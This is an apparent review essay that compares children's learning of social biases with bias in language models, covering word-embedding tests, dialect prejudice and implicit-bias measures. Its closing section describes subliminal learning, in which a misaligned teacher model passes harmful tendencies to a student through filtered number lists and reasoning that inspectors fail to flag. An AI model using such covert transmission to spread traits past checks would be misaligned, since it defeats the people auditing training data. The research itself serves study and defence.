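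The toddlers seem to have learned that this adult would get angry on seeing them pull the dumbbell apart, not that pulling it apart was bad. If the anger had convinced them that it was bad, they should have avoided it whether or not the adult could see them. They knew the adult's value and acted on it without adopting it. This makes the preschool experiments on bias harder to interpret, because an experimenter was always present to hear the child's answer. A child who points to the favoured woman may like her better, or may have learned which answer adults approve of. Leaving children to play unobserved with both women's toys, for example, would help to distinguish these explanations.

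The middle step of social referencing, identifying what an emotion is about, is easier for a language model than for an infant because a sentence usually names the target, as in "She was afraid of the dog." But the infant at the cliff also wants to reach its mother without falling. In pretraining, the model only learns to predict the mother's fear, and nothing in the training objective makes it avoid what she fears. A model working as an agent is closer to the infant's position because it has a task to finish, and a user's alarm about an unfamiliar program could be a reason to leave that program alone. To behave like Repacholi and Meltzoff's toddlers, it would also have to keep track of who could see its actions.

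### Copying what a person chose to do

Most of what children copy has no emotion attached to it. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket closed around herself with both hands. When the infants had a turn, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

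The researchers concluded that infants copy an odd action when it looks chosen. An adult whose hands were free could have used them, so she must have had a reason to use her head. If she was clutching a blanket, she had no alternative, so the infant could press the light in the easier way. This reasoning resembles that of the children who watched Squirrel take toys out of a box, for whom Squirrel's choice of a disc was informative only if other toys were available.

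Other psychologists think the infants were doing something simpler. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a light with its forehead needs both hands on the table for support. The adult whose hands were free also had them on the table, so her action was easier for infants to match. Bekkering, who had co-written the original study, was part of the team that tested this explanation (Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering, 2011). The team tested 95 infants of the same age in five versions of the task, varying how well infants could match the action and how efficient it looked. Ease of matching mattered more than apparent efficiency.

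Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants from the adult's head. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. The original difference may therefore be real without showing that one-year-olds reason about alternatives. Experiments on choices between toys provide stronger evidence of this reasoning, in slightly older children, than the forehead experiment does.

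### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy actions that they have good reason to think useless. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) describes an experiment in which Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps were unnecessary, which was obvious when the box was transparent but not when it was opaque. The chimpanzees copied every step on the opaque box but skipped the unnecessary ones on the transparent box, while the children copied the unnecessary steps on both. Psychologists call this overimitation, and it becomes more common with age, even into adulthood.

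Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to stop children from copying unnecessary actions. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to point out which of an adult's actions were "silly" and unnecessary, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open puzzle boxes using both useful and useless steps. They still copied the useless steps, even when they thought the experiment was over and had to check a box in a hurry, and even after the experimenter had warned them not to do anything unnecessary.

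The researchers concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as part of how the object works, and so copy useless steps in the mistaken belief that they are needed. Children copied far less when the useless step involved a separate object that did not touch the box. This supports the researchers' explanation, because a child who copied merely to please the adult should have copied that step too.

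Mistaken belief cannot fully explain overimitation, however. Kenward (2012) had 48 three- and five-year-olds watch an adult's demonstration alongside a puppet. When the puppet left out an unnecessary step, most of the children protested, some by saying what one should do. They protested even when the puppet had already reached the goal, which should have shown them that the step was unnecessary. These children seem to have learned a norm, a rule about the proper way to do something. Overimitation also increases with age, which fits norm learning better than mistaken belief, since adults understand how the boxes work better than toddlers do.

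According to Over and Carpenter, as summarised by Turner and colleagues, children also copy to show that they are like the other person. How closely they copy should then depend on whether they want to learn something or to be liked, and on how much they identify with the adult. Nielsen and Blank found some support for this. Children saw two adults operate the same device in different ways, then copied whichever adult stayed with them while they had their turn. Herrmann and colleagues found that children copied more exactly after watching two adults act in unison, which makes an action look like a ritual.

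These explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that children copy for more than one reason. The reason matters for social bias. Suppose a girl sees her father cross the road whenever he meets people from a certain group. If she thinks crossing keeps her and her father safe, she has acquired a false belief that friendly contact might correct. If she thinks crossing is what people do, she may object when her brother doesn't cross. If she copies to be like her father, she may stop when she is with someone else. Researchers have tested these predictions with boxes and puppets, and the same methods could test them with groups of people.

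Pretraining produces something that looks like overimitation without requiring any of these motives. A model that predicts how people write has to reproduce both their useful and useless habits. Fine-tuning on example responses also rewards matching the whole response, including any parts the writer did not need. For rational imitation, the model would have to represent what the demonstrator was trying to do and what else the demonstrator could have done, and then copy only the choices that those constraints do not explain. Text sometimes supplies this information, as when a writer mentions the blanket. But the best prediction of what the woman did is still that she used her head, and the prediction objective does not measure whether the model would do the same with its hands free.

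### Choosing whom to believe

Children learn more readily from some people than from others. In an experiment by Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), three- and four-year-olds listened to two people name familiar objects. One named them correctly, while the other made obvious mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. When the two then gave different names to an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed who was accurate tended to accept the name that person gave. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that preschoolers still preferred the more accurate person a week later.

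This selective trust depends on familiarity as well as accuracy. In another experiment, Corriveau and Harris found that children initially preferred to learn from a teacher they knew rather than one from another nursery. After the familiar teacher made a series of mistakes, four- and five-year-olds trusted her less, but three-year-olds went on trusting her.

Group membership also affects whom children copy. Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011) had four- and five-year-olds listen to one speaker with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. The speakers then silently showed different ways to use an unfamiliar object, and the children tended to copy the native speaker. They did so even when both speakers had talked nonsense, so the preference did not depend on the native speaker being easier to understand.

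A child who learns mainly from people with a familiar accent will also learn mainly those people's opinions of everyone else. Dunham and colleagues found that children more readily learn favorable information about their own group. Selective trust could add to that effect, because it rules out some sources before the child hears what they say.

To trust selectively, a model would need to connect each statement with its source and track how reliable that source had been. Pretraining text often provides the necessary clues, such as an author's name or a pattern of errors, and a model may learn to use them when they improve its predictions. But to predict a careless writer's text well, the model must also predict the mistakes, whereas a preschooler who hears someone call a ball a shoe has no such reason to learn to repeat the error.

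### What most people do against what they approve of

Children also pay attention to whether other people agree. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris found that preschoolers preferred information from someone who had agreed with a majority over information from a lone dissenter. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris, three- and four-year-olds sometimes agreed with three adults who had matched a line to one that was clearly the wrong length. In a later experiment, Asian-American children did so more often than White American children.

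Young children seem to be influenced more by how many people do something than by how many times it is done. Haun, Rekers and Tomasello showed two-year-olds three people who each dropped one ball into the same box, and a fourth who dropped three balls into another. The children preferred the box that three people had chosen. In pretraining, by contrast, a view that one person posts three times can influence a model as much as a view that three people each post once, unless the text helps the model tell the writers apart or developers remove the duplicates.

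A group can reveal its values through its own actions or through its reactions to others, and these can conflict. Turner and colleagues tested whether three-year-olds would follow a group's actions or its reactions. On video, four adults took turns opening a box by a slow, clumsy method to get a toy. A fifth then used a different method that was, on average, 3.6 times quicker. In one version, the four smiled and nodded, and one said "Yes, that's a great way to do it!" In another, they frowned, shook their heads and made disapproving noises. In a third, they did not react.

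Each child had a turn with three boxes. Whatever the group's reaction, the children usually tried the slow method first. They did so on an average of 2.91 boxes out of three when the group had approved of the quick method, 2.81 when it had disapproved and 2.45 when it had not reacted. In another version, three adults each showed the slow method once and the fifth adult showed the quick one three times. Children still started with the slow method on an average of 2.18 boxes, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing.

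So the majority's example strongly influenced the children, but the experiment is a weak test of whether emotional reactions matter. The group's reactions conflicted with its actions only in the approving version, and even there the group praised the quick method without criticising its own. With only 11 children in each version, the study could reliably detect only very large differences between versions (d of about 1.25). The scores were also so close to the maximum that disapproval could hardly have raised them. Turner and colleagues add that the reactions may have changed what the children thought of the quick method without changing what they did.

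The result is still relevant to the preschool videos, in which the children had little information besides the adults' reactions. At home, children also see whom their parents invite, sit beside and avoid. If actions outweigh reactions there too, parents who speak warmly about a minority but never spend time with anyone from it may teach their children more through their habits than through their warm manner. That would fit Castelli and colleagues' finding that parents' stated attitudes did not predict their children's, but the family data cannot separate the effects of parents' habits from those of their manner.

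### Whether infants judge others before they learn to

In these cases children use other people to find out what to think, but some psychologists believe that infants prefer kind people to unkind ones before they have had much chance to learn. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden character with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

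*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggested that infants may simply have liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing up and down at the top of the hill. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied that infants need to understand what the climber wants, and found that they preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top.

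Several attempts to repeat this kind of result failed. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a puppet show in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, and found no reliable preference either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

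The largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a ManyBabies project in which 37 laboratories on five continents followed one preregistered plan. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. Among infants who saw one character help a climber and another hinder it, 49.34% preferred the helper. Other infants saw the characters push an inanimate object, and 55.85% of them preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

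This is strong evidence that the hill experiment does not work as first reported, but weaker evidence about whether infants prefer kindness at all, because a different scene might show that preference better. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 infants who had watched characters help, comfort, share fairly or do the opposite, and estimated that 64% preferred the kinder one. It found no sign that researchers had left failures unpublished. But studies with larger samples found smaller effects, which suggests the true figure may be lower. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of the ManyBabies projects, warns that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods.

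*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reported a recent success with a different scene and measure. In the study, 24 infants watched videos in which a bear lost its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back, and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared together, infants looked at the helper for 10.06 seconds and the hinderer for 6.58, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The researchers took longer attention as a sign of preference, but it is not certain that the infants liked the helper better, since the experiment with invented words took longer attention as a sign that something was new. Both rabbits had appeared equally often, though, so the infants had noticed some difference between them.

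If infants do start with a preference for helpers, they have a value before any adult has demonstrated one, whereas a language model's random starting parameters contain no such preference. But this preference would not protect a child much against a biased adult, because biased adults are not unkind to everyone. Woo and colleagues then tested infants with rabbits that behaved the same way four times and the opposite way once. When the exception came last, only one of the main analyses found a preference for the kinder rabbit. When it came first, infants showed no preference. A parent who is loving at home and cold to some strangers is far less consistent than either rabbit. The five- to seven-year-olds in Kraków could hold a man's coldness against him, but an infant probably cannot yet do that with someone who is usually kind.

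## Measured associations in text and in trained models

Language is the clearest example of an input that children and language models share, though models do not see the facial expressions and actions that children also see. Researchers have measured which qualities everyday language links with which groups, and have looked for the same links in trained models. Finding a bias in language does not show that children or models pick it up.

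### How to measure an association in text

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the word embedding association test (WEAT), a version of the IAT that needs no human participants. A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. An early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), describes the method in detail. The researchers used 300-number vectors that another team had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

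The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in u and v and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The test compares two sets of target words, such as women's and men's names, on two sets of attribute words, such as words for home and words for work. Each name gets a difference score, which is its average similarity to the home words minus its average similarity to the work words. The effect size is then:

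(average score of women's names − average score of men's names) ÷ standard deviation of all the names' scores

In a made-up example with vectors of only two numbers, suppose that "home" is (1, 0) and "office" is (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Similarity to "home" | Similarity to "office" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lisa | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
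| John | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Paul | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The women's names average 0.44 and the men's −0.10, a gap of 0.54. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.327, so the effect size is 0.54 ÷ 0.327, or about 1.65 out of a maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the gap, researchers divide the same names into two equal sets in every other possible way and count how many of these divisions produce a larger gap. Four names allow only six divisions, so a real test needs more words.

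Effect sizes from the WEAT and the IAT mean different things, so a WEAT effect size of 1.65 isn't comparable to the same number in an experiment with children, where it would be enormous. An IAT effect size depends on how much people vary, whereas a WEAT effect size depends on how much words vary, and the text behind those words combines the writing of millions of people.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested word vectors trained on web text for biases that psychologists had already documented in people, and found every one. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size 1.50), and European American names were closer than African American names (1.41). Women's names were closer to family words and men's names to career words (1.81). The vectors also reflected employment patterns. Across 50 occupations, a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage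 of its US workers who were women. A link between "nurse" and women could therefore come from prejudice, from an accurate record of who works as a nurse, or from both.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also argued that researchers should check whether learning the language is enough to pass prejudice between generations before proposing a more complex account. This is a useful challenge to the family studies, because a child's biases might resemble her mother's only because both learned the language of their town. But language cannot be the full explanation, since the preschoolers in the 2017 video experiments came to prefer one of two women even though the actors had addressed both in identical words.

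The WEAT is based on the IAT, which was designed to measure implicit bias, but *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that a WEAT score combines explicit and implicit bias. A web page that openly insults a group and a novel that gives the group's members all the worst jobs could both shift the score in the same direction.

### The language that reaches children

Web text is a poor guide to what a three-year-old hears, so for *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (2021), Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues applied the test to seven collections of language by or for children and adults, totalling more than 65 million words. Their program learned its vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it, much as a language model predicts the next one. They tested four associations: women with good and men with bad, women with home and men with work, women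 with arts and men with science, and women with reading and men with maths. The average effect size was 0.57.

| Source of the language | Average of the four associations | Women with home, men with work |
|---|---|---|
| Children talking to parents | 0.61 | 0.69 (not significant) |
| Parents talking to children | 0.44 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Children's books, 1820–1922 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Children's films and television | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.97 |
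| Adults' telephone calls | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Books for adults | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Films and television for adults | 0.32 (not significant) | 0.69 (not significant) |

The averages are more reliable than the 28 separate results, only eight of which had a p value below .05. Films and television, the most recent material, had the weakest stereotypes, but the difference from the older books was statistically borderline (p = .06) and could also reflect differences between scripts and books.

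Parents' speech to their children did not link women with home and men with work. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest this is because most recordings were of mothers chatting at home, where "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon" are ordinary things to say. In the same conversations, the children's own speech leaned towards the stereotype. But the difference between the two scores is only about one and a half times its standard error, which is too small to conclude that the children had a stereotype their parents never voiced. The children's score also doesn't measure what any one child believed, because it pools the speech of thousands of children, and a child who often mentions her mother and the house together may only be describing her day.

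In *What might books be teaching young children about gender?* (2022), Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues studied 247 popular books for children aged five and under. They found three of the four stereotypes they tested: women with family and men with careers, women with language and men with maths, and women with art and men with maths. They did not find the fourth, which links women with good and men with bad. The three stereotypes were stronger in the children's books than in an equally large sample of adult fiction.

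Averaging word associations could miss what happens in a story, since "brave" counts the same in "Sally is brave" and "Sally is not brave". The researchers therefore asked 152 adults to read some of the books in full and describe the characters. The adults were more than twice as likely to call male characters "playful" or "fun" as female ones, and more than twice as likely to call female characters "caring" or "quiet".

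Girls and boys tend to get different books. Lewis and colleagues estimated each book's audience from how often online reviewers mentioned a daughter or niece rather than a son or nephew. Books with more female characters tended to have more girls in their audience (r = 0.53), as did books with more words that adults consider feminine (r = 0.37). Prystawski (2022) analysed 4,875 conversations between North American caretakers and children aged one to five, and found that differences in word frequency between girls' and boys' conversations strongly tracked the gender associations in news articles and web pages.

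A girl may therefore learn about dresses because people talk to her about dresses, even if nobody says that dresses are for girls. Lewis and colleagues suspect that children may learn less about the other gender than about their own. A model in pretraining has no gender, and developers do not choose its text to suit one. It gets books for girls and books for boys together, so it can learn both stereotypes equally well.

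### From the pattern to the learner

A program that computes word vectors is a very good statistical learner, so it can find patterns that a child would miss. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that word vectors greatly strengthen the signal in simple counts of which words occur together. In early trials with a related test, the raw counts gave much weaker results. A stereotype found in the vectors of a book collection may be too faint for a four-year-old to notice when the books are read aloud.

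The children might also notice the pattern without adopting it. The girls in the study by Lamer and colleagues learned from television clips what others would approve of, but their own preferences did not change. Lewis and colleagues say nobody has established whether these books teach children stereotypes, and they note that reading to children has only a small effect even on language skills. To find out, researchers would have to give children books with altered patterns and then measure what the children believe.

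People may put an association into the text they write, absorb it from the text they read, or both, so finding it in text and in people does not show which came first. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) examined the words that people and language models give when asked what a cue word brings to mind. In both, the gender associations of the answers depended on how abstract or concrete the cue was. The answers came from datasets that other teams had collected for other purposes, so nobody had chosen the cues to produce this result. However, the researchers scored how male or female each answer was using language models that had learned from similar text.

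Associations like these in a language model almost certainly come from training, because the model's parameters start out random. It is harder to tell which texts they came from and how they affect the model's behavior after fine-tuning.

### Dialect prejudice in earlier models

Fine-tuning can change a model's explicit statements about groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the writer's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned models did. The base models were probably continuing the sentence as human writers would.

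In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that a bias could survive fine-tuning if the prompt did not name the group. They tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English. In one pair, the first text began "I be so happy" and the second "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models what kind of person would say each text, without mentioning race. Other pairs differed in content as well as dialect, as real messages do, and gave similar results.

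Researchers compared the adjectives that language models associated with speakers of African American English with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in studies from 1933 to 2012. The models' adjectives agreed most with the answers from 1933 and hardly more than chance with those from 2012. In GPT-2 and two other early models, the five most strongly associated adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". But when the researchers asked the models explicitly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive and most resembled those from 2012.

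The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback. The adjectives they associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive, while those for speakers of the dialect were all negative. Raters may have marked down insults about named groups without considering dialect, in which case the training would have done little to change the models' associations with it.

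The models also showed this bias in hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose the death penalty for a murder defendant whose statement was in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard writing adequately explained the results.

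Dialect is an implicit cue, similar to the accent cue children use when they copy a person with a native accent rather than one with a foreign accent. But the cue in these tests came from the person being judged, whereas in the preschool videos it came from how someone else reacted to that person. Hofmann and colleagues identified a prejudice in the models and what triggered it, but not what kind of text the models had learned it from.

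### Word choices that contradict stated views

Bai and colleagues found a similar contradiction with their word-pairing test. They reported bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in their 2024 preprint, although Apsel and Jones give the total as 15 for the published 2025 version. Larger models tended to have stronger associations.

Models from the next two years produced similar results. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little stereotyping on direct questions but significant stereotyping on indirect ones in every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, with the word-pairing method. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but when pairing words they mostly matched the negative ones with "transgender" and the positive ones with "cisgender", in both Spanish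 and English.

A newer measure found associations even more reliably. *RPAM* (2026) detected every human association tested in GPT-2 and in two versions of Mistral, including one that its developers had tuned to follow instructions, so that tuning had not removed the associations. However, the researchers count finding a known stereotype as a success for the measure, and a measure chosen this way is better at confirming stereotypes than at showing that a model lacks one.

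The gap between implicit and explicit bias has narrowed in some models. On the *ImplicitBBQ* passages where the right answer was to decline to guess, all eight open-weight models were more biased when the text only hinted at a person's group than when it named the group. In the three closed models, bias scores were almost identical in both cases. These models also had trouble declining to guess, but their guesses were less stereotyped.

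Larger size did not reduce bias in the open-weight models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest bias score for hints (0.39), while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.23. One possible reason is that a model must be able to interpret a hint before it can stereotype someone because of it. Bai and colleagues similarly say that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, since it could come from a model that cannot recognise stereotypes.

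Apsel and Jones found that reasoning before answering also narrowed the gap in some models, but the effect varied by stereotype. It was largest for the link between race and guilt, and close to zero for skin tone and body weight. They suggest that words such as "dark" and "light" have meanings unrelated to people, so a model may not recognise the pairing as a stereotype. If so, the test may also overstate the original bias, because "dark" would be associated with unpleasant words even in a language without racism.

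Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced. The results support only the conclusion that closed models and some reasoning models have improved on these tests, while open-weight models have improved less. Apsel and Jones point out that a model with a lower score may be less biased or may only give better answers on this task.

### The same gap in people

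In people, a gap between stated bias and bias measured by the IAT appears with age. Baron and Banaji (2006), in *The Development of Implicit Attitudes*, gave a version of the test to White American six-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. All three age groups showed about the same pro-White bias on it. When asked directly, six-year-olds also favoured White people, ten-year-olds did so much less, and adults reported liking both racial groups equally.

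Adults teach children not to say prejudiced things, but the children's underlying associations stay as they were. Human feedback seems to have had a very similar effect on the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, which learned from raters not to write such things but kept the underlying associations. Bai and colleagues designed their test with this comparison in mind, though they caution against comparing its scores directly with people's IAT scores.

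Politeness may explain much of both gaps, but probably not all of them. An adult who reports equal liking may sincerely have come to reject the prejudice, even if their IAT score has not changed. The preschoolers whose stated racial bias was unrelated to their score on an implicit measure had little time to learn such politeness. The two measures may pick up different things, or both may just be unreliable at that age.

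Direct and indirect questions can also give different answers when there is no reason to be polite. Apsel and Jones asked models to rate neutral words, some of which usually appear near unpleasant words (such as "cause") and some near pleasant ones (such as "restore"). The ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly, but on the pairing test the models tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. People show the same discrepancy. Developers are unlikely to have trained models to be tactful about the word "cause", so politeness probably doesn't explain the difference. The evidence is thin, because Apsel and Jones used only four words of each kind and could easily have missed a real difference in the ratings.

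The tests differ more than their names suggest. Someone taking the IAT has to sort the words as instructed, whatever they believe, so only their speed reveals an association. A model taking the word-pairing test assigns each word itself and could divide them evenly. The human equivalent would be asking someone to write "Julia" or "Ben" beside each word on a list, with no time limit. Many people would treat this as a puzzle about stereotypes and give the stereotypical answers without agreeing with them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) similarly argues that the test is indirect but not necessarily implicit, because answers could come from deliberate reasoning about categories.

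On this view, the word-pairing test measures whether a model knows a stereotype, and perhaps whether the model will use it when nothing else guides the answer. To find out whether the model has adopted the stereotype, researchers have to look at how it behaves.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Psychologists have argued for years about whether IAT scores predict how people treat others, and the evidence is mixed. Researchers have had the same difficulty linking measured bias to behavior in language models. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which biases in a model's internal representations had little relation to biases in its output.

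They therefore gave the models decisions to make. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. In another, it decided which of two candidates, one Black and one White, to recommend for a job as an executive and which for a job as a secretary. On average, the models' decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, though the bias was weaker than on the word-pairing test. The models refused to decide in about 20% of cases.

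GPT-4's word pairings predicted its decisions. Each extra point on the pairing score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. If the biased choice were 50% likely at a score of 0, it would be about 73% likely at a score of 1. The word vectors of the same prompts predicted the decisions less well.

However, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt, so its own list pairing Julia with weddings was already in the text when it assigned the workshops. It may simply have stayed consistent with that list. Using separate conversations would avoid the problem, but the researchers wanted to pair each decision with its own score, as psychologists do with individual people.

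Much of the bias also depended on having to choose between two people. When the researchers described only one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 was less biased. It supported women studying science 91% of the time and women studying humanities 100% of the time. A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a clear preference, as it may have done in the preschool video experiments. The leaning can still do harm, because an employer with one job and two applicants also has to choose.

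### Voices and gestures

All these tests use written words, which keep a dialect's grammar but lose the accent and tone. Much of what children learn from is tone, posture and facial expression. Hofmann and colleagues adapted their test from one in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also describe research in which landlords discriminated against callers based on voice alone, and in which listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal in African American English than in standard English.

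A model that learns from video could, in principle, receive the same signals as the preschoolers. To test this, researchers could use the silent television clips that Weisbuch and colleagues made. They could train one copy of a video model on the pro-White clips and an identical copy on the pro-Black ones, then show both copies new people with nobody on screen reacting to them. If the copies described those people differently, the models would have learned a bias from nonverbal behavior alone. To help show whether each copy had also adopted the bias, researchers could ask it to predict how others would treat the new people and, separately, to choose between them for a task.

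## Training experiments in which the data never state the value

When a language model links women with home, researchers can seldom tell which of the billions of sentences in its training text produced that link. They can find out more by fine-tuning one copy of a model on data they generated themselves, fine-tuning another copy on slightly different data, and comparing the two. Since 2025, such experiments have produced models with preferences, and sometimes broadly harmful behaviour, that are never mentioned in their fine-tuning data.

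### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the standard demonstration of subliminal learning, which *Nature* published in April 2026:

1. The researchers take a language model and give it a standing instruction saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and it replies with more numbers.
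3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student, in many different wordings, what its favourite animal is.

Students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. These control students had also trained on lists of numbers, so training on numbers alone does not explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems.

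The filter could have missed some hint about owls, so Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and asked language models to look for the trait. Neither method reliably detected it.

In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned and tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. Students also became misaligned when trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about maths problems, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the right answer. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with number lists in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, and 29.55% of the student's answers were malicious. They cut this to 6.45% by penalising the student during training whenever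 it moved too far in the direction of the trait.

### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Let θ₀ stand for the parameters from which both models start. Making the teacher like owls changes its parameters slightly, to θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the change and ε is its small size. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step, s, towards the teacher's output on some prompt x. The theorem states that, if the steps are small enough,

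s · d ≥ 0

This means that the student's parameters move towards the teacher's or, at worst, sideways. The prompt can be about anything.

The reasoning is short if training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let J be the table of derivatives that shows how much each output on prompt x changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd. The step that reduces this difference fastest is s = ηεJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Multiplying by d gives

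s · d = ηε|Jd|²

which cannot be negative because it contains a square. If the liking for owls makes no difference to the teacher's output on a prompt, then Jd is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

A made-up model with only two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose both start at 1, the model writes the number a + b, and b also sets how much it likes owls. Raising b to 1.1 in the teacher makes it like owls more and changes the number it writes from 2 to 2.1. A student with the same starting parameters then learns to write 2.1. Training raises a and b equally, to 1.05 each, so the student comes to like owls more too.

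Suppose a different student writes a − b, starting with a = 3 and b = 1, so it also writes 2 at first. To make it write 2.1, training raises a to 3.05 and lowers b to 0.95, so the same lesson makes this student like owls less. In a real network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others, so networks that start from different random values can respond to the same lesson as differently as these two students.

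The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the student is no longer at θ₀ after the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined longer training using Cloud and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The experiment uses a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student then learns to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise.

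Across 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The training steps were on average almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, but they pointed at least slightly towards it 78% of the time. This small but persistent component was responsible for the students' digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students learned to match the meaningless outputs just as well.

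Liu, Dong and colleagues saw a similar accumulation in language models. The strength of the teacher's trait in a single example correlated only weakly with the effect of training on that example (0.05 to 0.27). When they grouped examples by the strength of the trait and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85.

The teacher also has to stay close to the shared starting point. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained the digit teacher with larger steps, which moved it further from that point. At one setting the teacher still classified 95% of digits correctly, but its student did no better than chance because the teacher's outputs no longer moved the student's parameters in a useful direction.

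### Teachers and students with different base models

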